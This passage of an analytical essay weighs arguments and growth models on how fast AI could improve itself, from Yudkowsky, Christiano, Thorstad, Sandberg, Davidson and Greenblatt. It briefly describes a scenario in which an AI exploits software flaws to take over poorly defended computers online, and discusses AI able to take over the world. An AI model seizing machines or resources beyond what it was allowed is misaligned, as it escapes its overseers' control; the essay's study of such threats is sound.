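The ratio helps organise the debate, because most of the arguments concern either optimisation power or recalcitrance. But it follows from how Bostrom defines the two quantities, so it is not in itself a reason to expect high optimisation power or low recalcitrance.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* looks for evidence about the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence. Yudkowsky begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

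Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are delayed. Without them, *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

This comparison makes a distinction that "Hard Takeoff" does not, between how much each generation multiplies the reaction and how quickly the next generation follows. The same *k* can produce growth more than a thousand times faster if the generations of neutrons follow one another more quickly. Yudkowsky's scenario likewise needs both high returns and short rounds of improvement. He imagines an AI that improves by rewriting its software or getting access to existing machines, without waiting for new chip factories.

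He describes three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy's doubling time falls to somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
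- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each gain in intelligence wasn't much harder than the one before. He also cites brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so when better neural "software" evolved, natural selection could have kept the same abilities in a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that the better software had made extra brain tissue more valuable.

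This is a reasonable argument against anyone who thinks that every step up in intelligence needs an exponentially larger brain, but it can't be used to tell combustion from explosion. Yudkowsky himself admits that the growth in brain size shows very little about how large the returns were, and he thinks the difficulty of improving intelligence almost certainly follows different curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers.

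Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to forecast something unprecedented. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law at its usual pace past the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky argued that it would be equally naive to assume that engineers running on the chips would double computing power in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and reach infinity after 36 months. He didn't believe these numbers, but he thought they pointed in the right direction.

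Hanson distrusted reasoning of this kind. He wanted people to show that new concepts worked on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky objected to relying on past trends because everybody chooses a different one. Kurzweil chose Moore's law and Hanson chose earlier economic transitions, so they got different answers. Both criticisms are fair, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own approach gave only vague predictions. He wrote that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take years, months, days or seconds. The paper therefore makes a much better case for high returns than for a short takeoff.

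### Christiano's slightly worse machine

Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. An AI that could transform the world overnight should therefore come after one that could transform it more slowly. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

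Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. He expected AI powerful enough to produce 50 per cent annual growth to arrive years before AI powerful enough to produce 100 per cent.

He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so it is no surprise that this ability appeared abruptly in humans. AI developers want every system to be useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. But he wasn't certain that takeoff would be slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at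 about a third.

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in an online discussion the two later published. He agreed that every powerful AI will have forerunners, but denied that they must appear years earlier or have a large effect. He argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology might have less than 10 per cent of the impact. For example, no currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. Fermi's critical nuclear pile did have a nearly critical forerunner, but only about an hour earlier.

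Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow adoption might keep weaker AI from having much effect on world output. He said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was for approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients got it.

His most direct reply to the point about mediocre self-improvement was that a reactor behaves very differently when *k* is 1.001 than when it is 0.999. This is true in the long run, but a reaction with a *k* of 1.001 takes 693 rounds to double, which is nearly two years if each round takes a day and less than twelve hours if each takes a minute. A hard takeoff of this kind therefore needs very short rounds or a sudden jump to a *k* well above 1. Christiano argued that if the final system could run away in a day, an earlier one could have run away in a month and would have done so first.

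Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a sharp break in a trend. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where the best work had come from individual programmers. He expected companies to invest so much in advanced AI that few easy gains would be left. Whether a field is crowded, however, depends on how broadly it is defined. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships. Similarly, many people could be working on AI while only one small group works on the method that turns out to matter.

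Christiano's test is clear, but it measures only how much warning economic growth would provide, which is one part of the dispute. A takeoff would count as slow under his test even if world output doubled over four years and AI then went from human level to far beyond it in a week. AI could also improve steadily for ten years while regulation kept it out of most industries, then fail the test because output surged when the rules changed.

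AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sides with Christiano on sudden jumps. It finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, but it treats the question as open.

### Thorstad's objection and the best answer to it

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He stresses that such growth would have to last a long time, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Rapid growth also often levels off. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to past population growth, projected that the world's population would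 reach infinity by 2026.

Thorstad thinks that claims this strong need equally strong evidence, and that their defenders haven't provided it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, argued that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

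He also gives reasons to expect them to fall. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into it.

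The best answer is that ideas do get harder to find, but what matters is whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Under Moore's law, for example, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. If an eighteenfold fall in research productivity was spread evenly over them, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before.

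If computers did all the research, research effort would double whenever computing power did. The first doubling would take 24 months, the next just under 14, and the one after that about 8. All the later doublings would also fit within the first five years. Diminishing returns would prevent this acceleration only if each doubling needed more than twice as much effort as the last. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of rapid growth already include diminishing returns, so showing that returns diminish doesn't refute those models. The outcome depends on how steeply they diminish, and figures for chips can't establish that for AI software.

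Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. His examples include chess and Go, which use the Elo rating scale. But equal steps on that scale multiply a player's odds of winning by equal amounts, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Better algorithms matter too. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while running at about a fifth of the speed. Nobody knows how to convert Elo points into research ability, so neither fact proves that intelligence will grow exponentially. The same uncertainty weakens Thorstad's use of the ratings.

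Physical limits will end any period of growth, but they may lie far above human intelligence. Signals in the brain, for example, travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to sudden progress. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process enormously and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. At that speed, ten years of research would still take only one, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out a takeoff of a few hours but not one of a year or two.

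Yudkowsky argues that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, can look for ways around its bottlenecks. That may work when the obstacle is a badly designed algorithm. But the five-year calculation assumes that every new chip is available as soon as the AI designs it. A real AI would have to wait for somebody to build the factory, unless it could find enough improvements in software alone.

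## The argument that spare hardware would make progress sudden

An AI that improves its own software does not have to wait for new chips if it already has many more machines than it needs. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that whether it has them depends on whether hardware or software was the last thing developers lacked. If it was hardware, the first human-level AI will be expensive and rare, but if it was software, cheap hardware will already be available when somebody writes the program.

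### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

They examined a forecast that Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had each made in some form. The forecast was that computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades. Once that much power was cheap, somebody would probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so it would probably arrive before 2060.

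The argument is weak where it assumes that cheap hardware will lead to working software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg listed fields where better hardware had helped, including chess, text processing and computer vision. But hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

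If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears as soon as researchers can afford a computer powerful enough to run it. That leaves no machines for a second copy, so the AI's further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, computers keep getting cheaper long after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI, and the first one can use all the extra power at once.

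A simple example gives a sense of the numbers. A project has a fixed budget, which in year 0 buys just enough hardware to run one copy of a human-level AI. Hardware per dollar doubles every two years, so after *t* years the budget buys enough for

$$\text{copies} = 2^{t/2}$$

The project starts with one copy if the software is ready in year 0, 32 copies if it is ready in year 10, and 1,024 if it is ready in year 20.

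By year 20 both projects can run 1,024 copies, but the early project has also had twenty years of work from its AI. The late project gives people less warning, because its number of copies goes from zero to 1,024 in a day instead of growing over two decades. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a late arrival to be more abrupt, but no reason to think that waiting produces more powerful AI by any given date.

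Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early singularity that at first grows only about as fast as Moore's law, and that pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to see a coherent argument for a late but smooth one. A sharp singularity worried him because it would leave little time to make the AI docile, and because the rewards for being first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. He had no easy remedy. Institutions could prepare for the breakthrough, but almost nobody would be expecting it. Slowing Moore's law might help, but he asked who would want to do that. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce, but emulation could stall on the neuroscience and create its own overhang.

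A late but smooth arrival is easier to defend than Sandberg suggests, because his argument treats the software as either missing or finished. Suppose that in year 10 researchers have a clumsy program that needs 32 times as much computing power as the polished version they will write by year 20, and their budget can already run one copy of it. The project then goes from one copy to 1,024 over ten years, which is faster than Moore's law but slow enough for everyone to see. Spare hardware makes wasteful methods practical, and people who use them consume the overhang before it gets very large. The arrival would be sudden only if the software depended on a missing insight that no amount of extra hardware could replace.

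### What more hardware would buy

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to its hardware, whether the AI used it to run more copies of itself, run faster or think better, although these have different effects.

More copies help when the work can be divided. A thousand copies can test a thousand designs at once, but they can't speed up a job in which each step depends on the result of the last. This is a problem for the 2010 argument, in which spare hardware accumulates because the software arrives late. According to Sandberg, the software is late because adding researchers does little to speed up insights and experiments. But copies of an artificial researcher are additional researchers, so the same bottleneck limits what they can do with the spare hardware. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, there is little reason to expect 10,000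 copies to do it.

Running faster avoids part of this problem. A single copy that thinks 1,024 times as fast as a person does nearly three years of thinking in a day, and it can take the steps in order. Anna Salamon (2011) of the Singularity Institute listed speed among four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. She reasoned that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may by then be able to run AI at far more than human speed. Physical experiments would still take as long as before. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also declined to assume that faster computers necessarily mean faster "thought".

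A larger model might have better ideas, whereas more copies of the same model would only have more ideas. Yudkowsky argued in "Hard Takeoff" that four chimpanzees can't match one human, even though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In the same way, a thousand scientists who have read a whole field's papers between them can't do what one mind containing all the papers could, because they have to exchange ideas in words. By this reasoning, a thousand copies would be much less capable than a mind a thousand times larger. But to get a larger language model, developers have to train a new one, which takes time as well as hardware. They can instead let the existing model work on a problem for longer, which takes less of both and can sometimes improve its answers as well as produce more of them.

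Copies of one model have some advantages over a human team. As devrandom pointed out in the 2024 post on compute overhang, if one copy learns something through further training, its developer can send the update to all the others. Readers disagreed about how well this would work. One objected that training a model on a new task tends to make it slightly worse at its old ones, so a million separately trained copies would not merge cleanly. Another replied that large training runs already combine updates from thousands of chips. A third suggested that identical copies might share blind spots. Someone else doubted that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would be as clever as a future GPT-7, since combining many calls to a model had so far brought only modest gains.

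### Yudkowsky's uranium pile and fast processors

Yudkowsky had made two arguments about spare hardware in 2008, and neither requires years of waiting for software.

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then exploits weaknesses in common software to take over poorly defended computers across the internet. Alternatively, it gets more computers legally, by finding work so profitable that it can rent a vast number of machines and needs only half of them to earn the rent for all. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five.

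Five years is too slow for a hard takeoff, so the argument depends on the improvements that follow. Each later improvement to the program runs on 10,000 times as many machines, and Yudkowsky expected it to lead to more new improvements than it would have before. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile. Many neutrons escape a small pile before they hit anything, but in a larger pile each neutron has more uranium to pass through and is more likely to split another atom. Adding uranium can therefore be enough to push *k*, the number of new neutrons per neutron, above 1.

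The comparison only partly works. Extra machines would shorten each round of improvement, but that is like shortening the time between generations of neutrons, which leaves *k* unchanged. They would raise *k* only if they helped the AI find improvements that it would otherwise have missed, however long it searched. Yudkowsky recognised that this depends on the program. He said he would not fear Cyc, a database of hand-entered common-sense knowledge, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. His argument for better programs contrasted human evolution, which multiplied brain size by about five over some five million years, with an AI that might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. This shows how much faster an AI's hardware could grow, but not how much the AI would gain from it.

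Yudkowsky's other argument was based on the speed gap between processors and neurons. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that a real-time brain process can take no more than about a hundred sequential steps, because neurons fire so slowly. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's billions of neurons mostly make up for this by looking up stored answers. If so, a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power. One reader called this plainly false, saying that the brain does perform an enormous number of calculations at once.

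Language models allow a partial test. By Yudkowsky's figures, a processor is 20 million times as fast as a neuron. Yet *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* reported that language models then typically produced only 30 to 40 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, about three-quarters of an English word on average, so 40 tokens a second is roughly six times the usual human reading speed. According to devrandom, specialised chips produced 300 tokens a second from a fairly large model, or about 45 times reading speed. Models run so much slower than the processor because each token has to pass through all the layers in order, and because moving data takes time.

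A model can also take in a long document all at once. It could have ten copies each follow a different line of thought on a problem, then read all ten results together. These advantages are real, but far smaller than 20 million to one. Yudkowsky was writing about well-designed software that nobody had yet written, so his claim about what is possible could still be right. But AI has become widely useful without a sudden jump in thinking speed as large as he had in mind.

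### How training leaves room for copies

In Shulman and Sandberg's account, an overhang builds up before the necessary software exists. Modern AI has another source of spare capacity, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each token of training data and each parameter, which is one of the adjustable numbers in the model. Running the model takes about two operations per token and parameter. Suppose that a cluster trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds. If it works equally efficiently afterwards, the number of tokens it can process per second is

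$$R = \frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

The number of copies that the training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size if the training data and training time stay the same. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing power to run, but training it also takes a cluster ten times as powerful. One of devrandom's readers noted that developers usually give larger models more data as well, which raises the number of copies further.

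devrandom applied the idea to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, so the whole cluster could produce 48 million. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 1.2 million copies.

The result depends heavily on how long training takes. Llama 3's training data contained 15 trillion tokens, so by the formula above, 48 million tokens a second corresponds to a training run of about eleven days. A smaller cluster that needed ninety days to train on the same data could run only about 145,000 copies. This helps explain why *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives a lower figure for a much larger project. It assumes a year-long run on a quarter of the world's AI chips, and estimates that the same hardware could then produce 23 million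 tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second.

Neither calculation is about an AI that can do everything a person can. devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for one, partly because a child's senses take in a broadly similar amount of data. But his estimate for twenty years of childhood was about 6,000 trillion bits, thirty times the 200 trillion for Llama 3. If human-level AI needed thirty times as much data and developers trained it in the same eleven days, there would be room for thirty times as many copies. A different method that learned from much less data would leave room for far fewer.

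According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a company that started with devrandom's cluster would have sixteen times as much computing power after two years, enough to run about 19 million copies of the same model. Newer models may well need more calculation per token. If they need ten times as much, the company could run 1.9 million copies. Tenfold is only a guess, because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but the increase would have to be about twentyfold to bring the number of copies below a million.

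The AI company Anthropic has published how many agents it runs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and testing code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. That is a fortieth of devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million. The estimate could still be right, because it counts the copies the hardware could run if it did nothing else, and Anthropic also needs chips to train models and serve customers.

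The figures are more useful as evidence of what large numbers of imperfect copies can do. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task under human supervision, and that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to Globaia, a website that summarises findings by the independent evaluator METR, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI. If this uncertain, second-hand estimate is right, a doubling is a modest gain from tens of thousands of agents, and it came before any of them could replace a human researcher.

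*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* had predicted something similar. Developers would be able to produce so many tokens that AI could contribute more to research than people do, even while each token was still worth less than a second of a human researcher's thinking. Many weaker systems would therefore change AI research before any single system matched an expert. According to the essay, this works only if numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Otherwise, people would keep doing most of the research until AI became good enough, and AI would then overtake them by a huge margin.

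The case for a sudden jump requires copies of an AI to be of little use just below human level and extremely useful just above it. That could happen if research depends on a few hard steps that a weaker AI always gets wrong, because more copies would fail at the same steps. But many kinds of work have no such step, or have one that a person can do for the AI.

The copies argument can also be made about AI that has not reached human level in everything. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies it to AI that can do all the work of AI research. Forethought argues that soon after developers have such a system, they could run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. These could look for better software to run on existing hardware, without waiting for factories to make more chips.

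### Why the hardware may not be spare

Shulman and Sandberg's contrast is strongest if researchers can discover the software without much hardware. But good algorithms may come from large experiments. In that case, the software would arrive only after powerful hardware had become common, and researchers would already be using that hardware to look for it. Artificial researchers would also use chips that their experiments need. A laboratory that runs artificial researchers on half of its 100,000 chips has only 50,000 left to test their ideas.

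Much of the world's hardware is also busy. AI Impacts' account of a hardware overhang assumes that owners can divert their machines to running powerful AI. In 2026, AI chips were in heavy demand. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that leading AI companies feared they had spent too little on compute. The following month, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and customers were still asking for more.

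Buying large amounts of new hardware also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the delay between starting a project and releasing a product grows with every tenfold increase in scale. Organisations outside the top laboratories own much of the existing compute, which they use for work such as image generation, biology, robotics and product recommendations.

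A company can still reassign chips that are in use, though. It can stop one of its own training runs or limit how much its customers use, and would have good reason to if an artificial researcher were worth more than the lost revenue. In devrandom's scenario, the copies run on the cluster that has just finished training, so the company does not need anyone else's machines. The shortage makes it much harder to expand suddenly across the world's hardware, but it is a weaker obstacle to expansion within a company that already owns many chips.

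One of devrandom's readers questioned whether a few million copies could outcompete more than eight billion people. devrandom replied that the AI would be much more capable than an average person, and that people have a civilisation to keep running, while the copies could concentrate on AI research. A reader then asked why the copies would do AI research if other work was more valuable and, if it wasn't, why many more people weren't already doing AI research. Part of the answer may be that it takes years to train a human researcher, whereas a company can copy a finished AI as soon as it has a free machine. This makes a rapid increase in research staff plausible, but it doesn't show how much research they would get done.

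Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports. The company could remove this bottleneck by letting AI approve the code, at some risk, but others would be harder to remove. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reprints Sandberg's list of possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, to argue that such limits don't rule out an intelligence explosion. The list includes investment, software complexity, the time needed to gather information from experiments, and the speed at which machines can exchange data. Spare hardware directly relieves only one item on the list, the shortage of hardware. If the next research step is a three-month training run, a million copies of an AI have to wait three months for the result, just as one would.

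## Growth models and expert forecasts of how long a takeoff would last

In a standard economic model of research, new ideas help produce further ideas but also become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Charles Jones's 1995 version of this model to AI. With a few added assumptions, the model gives a rough estimate of how long a takeoff would last.

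Let *S* be the level of AI software. It doubles when developers can run twice as many copies of the same AI on the same chips, or when they improve the AI's abilities by an amount that is worth as much. Let *L* be research labour. The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{a}S^{-b}$$

Here *a* measures how much extra researchers help, *b* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and *c* sets the overall pace. If people do the research and companies keep doubling their research labour at a steady rate, then in the long run software doubles *a*/*b* times for each doubling of labour. This ratio is the return to software research, *r*.

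If AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to *S*, because better software means more or better artificial researchers. The growth rate becomes *c* times *S* to the power *a* − *b*, so growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. This is the earlier equation for self-improving AI, with its single exponent split into two parts that researchers can try to measure.

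### How much depends on r

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that the first doubling of software takes six months. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 7 per cent more if *r* is 0.8. The table gives the time for ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as good. It also gives the time if AI makes research eight times faster from the start.

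| *r* | First doubling takes six months | First doubling takes 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.0 | 60 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.8 | 84 months | 10.4 months |

How long ten doublings take depends more on the initial speed of research than on whether *r* is above or below 1, the value people often treat as the line between an intelligence explosion and a fizzle. Research that starts eight times faster finishes all ten within a year, even when returns diminish too steeply for growth to accelerate. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take nearly four years even when growth accelerates.

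If the first doubling takes six months, no value of *r* makes the whole takeoff last only days. Doubling the number of researchers will rarely more than double the pace of research, so *a* should be at most 1. If *a* is exactly 1 and ideas never get harder to find, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and ten doublings take almost exactly a year. The last five take only 11 days in total, which is fast enough to fit the takeoffs described by Vinge and by Yudkowsky in 2001, but developers could have measured the acceleration for nearly a year before that. For the whole takeoff to be short, research must be very fast at the start, or there must be a jump that the equation leaves out.

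The equation also has no upper limit, and it doesn't distinguish between a thousand times as many copies of an AI and one far more intelligent AI.

### From Davidson's first model to Forethought's

Tom Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His "compute-centric" framework assumes that an AI's abilities depend on effective compute, meaning the compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, it contributes more to research on chips and software, and its economic value attracts more investment. Both the research and the investment raise effective compute further.

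Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could automate 20 per cent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate all of it. His median estimate was about three years. He gave about a one in four chance that it would take less than a year and a one in ten chance that it would take less than three months. These figures depended on guesses about how much training compute full automation would need and how much less the first 20 per cent would need. He made them before companies had much experience of using AI agents in their own research.

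In the 2025 Forethought paper on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked a narrower question. They considered whether software progress would accelerate by itself, with hardware held fixed, if AI could do all the work of AI research. They thought the available estimates of *r* leaned above 1, which made this a serious possibility. They did not claim that software research accelerates when only people do it. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work among studies that find the condition for acceleration is not met without further feedback.

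Davidson's estimate of *r* shows how much judgement goes into the number. He started from Epoch AI's finding for computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research population. He then made several adjustments:

- He doubled the figure to 2.8, because developers can use a more efficient training method to make a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity by about 2.5.
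- He raised it to 4 to allow for improvements after the main training, such as better prompts and further training on particular tasks.
- He lowered it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year.
- He lowered it further for other reasons, including the loss of the new ideas that come from working with ever larger machines.

His final median estimate of *r* was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the logarithm of *r* is uniformly distributed over that range, *r* has a 58 per cent chance of being above 1. But several of his adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so modestly revising any of them could move the median below 1.

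Davidson and Houlden put this range into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They also assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. The simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the result of each set. They estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

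The percentages are only as reliable as the ranges behind them. To estimate the limits of software, the two researchers interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain and asked reviewers to check the results. One of them, replying to a reader, called these estimates "especially speculative". He accepted that the true uncertainty was far greater than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20 per cent figure therefore applies only within the chosen ranges, and he would not defend it as a measured probability.

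### Greenblatt's estimate and a correction

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate *r* from the recent history of language models. In a comment on an essay he wrote with Mallen, he put the chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible at about 50 per cent. By this he meant growth that accelerates while hardware stays fixed, and that is large enough to add roughly five years of algorithmic progress to the existing trend.

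He estimated that algorithms were improving by a factor of three to four each year, while hardware grew fourfold a year and research labour about twofold. He counted the growth in labour as 1.6-fold because larger teams duplicate some of their work. To estimate how much each input contributed, he asked how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of their compute. Some informal polling and his own guesses suggested they would be 2.5 times slower, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour.

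Greenblatt's first calculation from these figures favoured a singularity, but Greenblatt later marked it as wrong and referred readers to a correction by a commenter called Deep. In the corrected version, weighting the growth of the two inputs gives a combined research input that rises about 2.3-fold a year. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of that input. But only labour, which has a weight of 0.6, would grow in a software-only singularity, so the relevant value of *r* is 0.9. If software improves fourfold a year, it is 0.99.

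Even the corrected figure does not account for how gains in algorithmic efficiency translate into useful research. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to train a given model, while *r* depends on how much useful research their AI can do. Greenblatt had first assumed that the two rise in proportion. After reading Davidson's argument, he thought it more likely that doubling efficiency would quadruple the useful research, because developers get a model that is more capable as well as one that needs less compute. This would double *r* to 1.8. Whether the same history implies a gradual slowdown or a strong acceleration therefore depends on this conversion, which nobody has measured well.

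Greenblatt and Mallen avoid part of this problem by asking whether a developer could build AI able to take over the world before anyone has used AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. Greenblatt thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that this would be feasible if AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040. The answer affects how much warning people would get, because factories take a long time to build and involve many companies, so a boom in chip production would show the world that AI was causing sweeping changes.

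The essay gives several ways to reach such AI without accelerating growth. Automation might speed up research only once, but by enough to carry AI past the dangerous level. A large algorithmic advance might make further gains easy. Or existing chip production might be enough, a possibility the essay equates with a hardware overhang. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote it, AI chips made up about 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production, so in principle the company could have raised AI chip output more than sixfold by turning away its other customers.

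A reader doubted that software would outpace hardware and spending in this way. Developers had always improved algorithms while increasing hardware and spending, and the reader saw no reason for algorithms to become unusually important just as AI became capable of a takeover. This is a good reason to distrust models that hold hardware fixed, because they describe a future in which only one input keeps growing, while nearly all the data come from years in which all of them grew.

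### When research also needs experiments

Greenblatt's weights imply that researchers can always replace missing compute with enough extra labour. But labour may be a poor replacement for compute if researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2 per cent more compute per researcher when σ is 2, and about half a per cent more when σ is 0.5. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can keep adding one to make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output.

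A small difference in σ can have a large effect. In a laboratory where labour and compute have equal weight, increasing labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same raises effective research effort about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, and even unlimited labour could only double it. The limit is less severe when σ is closer to 1. At 0.8, unlimited labour could raise research effort sixteenfold, so even when labour and compute are complements, there can be a large burst of progress before compute holds it back.

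Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for AI that can replace human researchers while hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, software growth can become explosive under the same condition as before, that *r* is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

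They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies were using much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour and compute are good substitutes.

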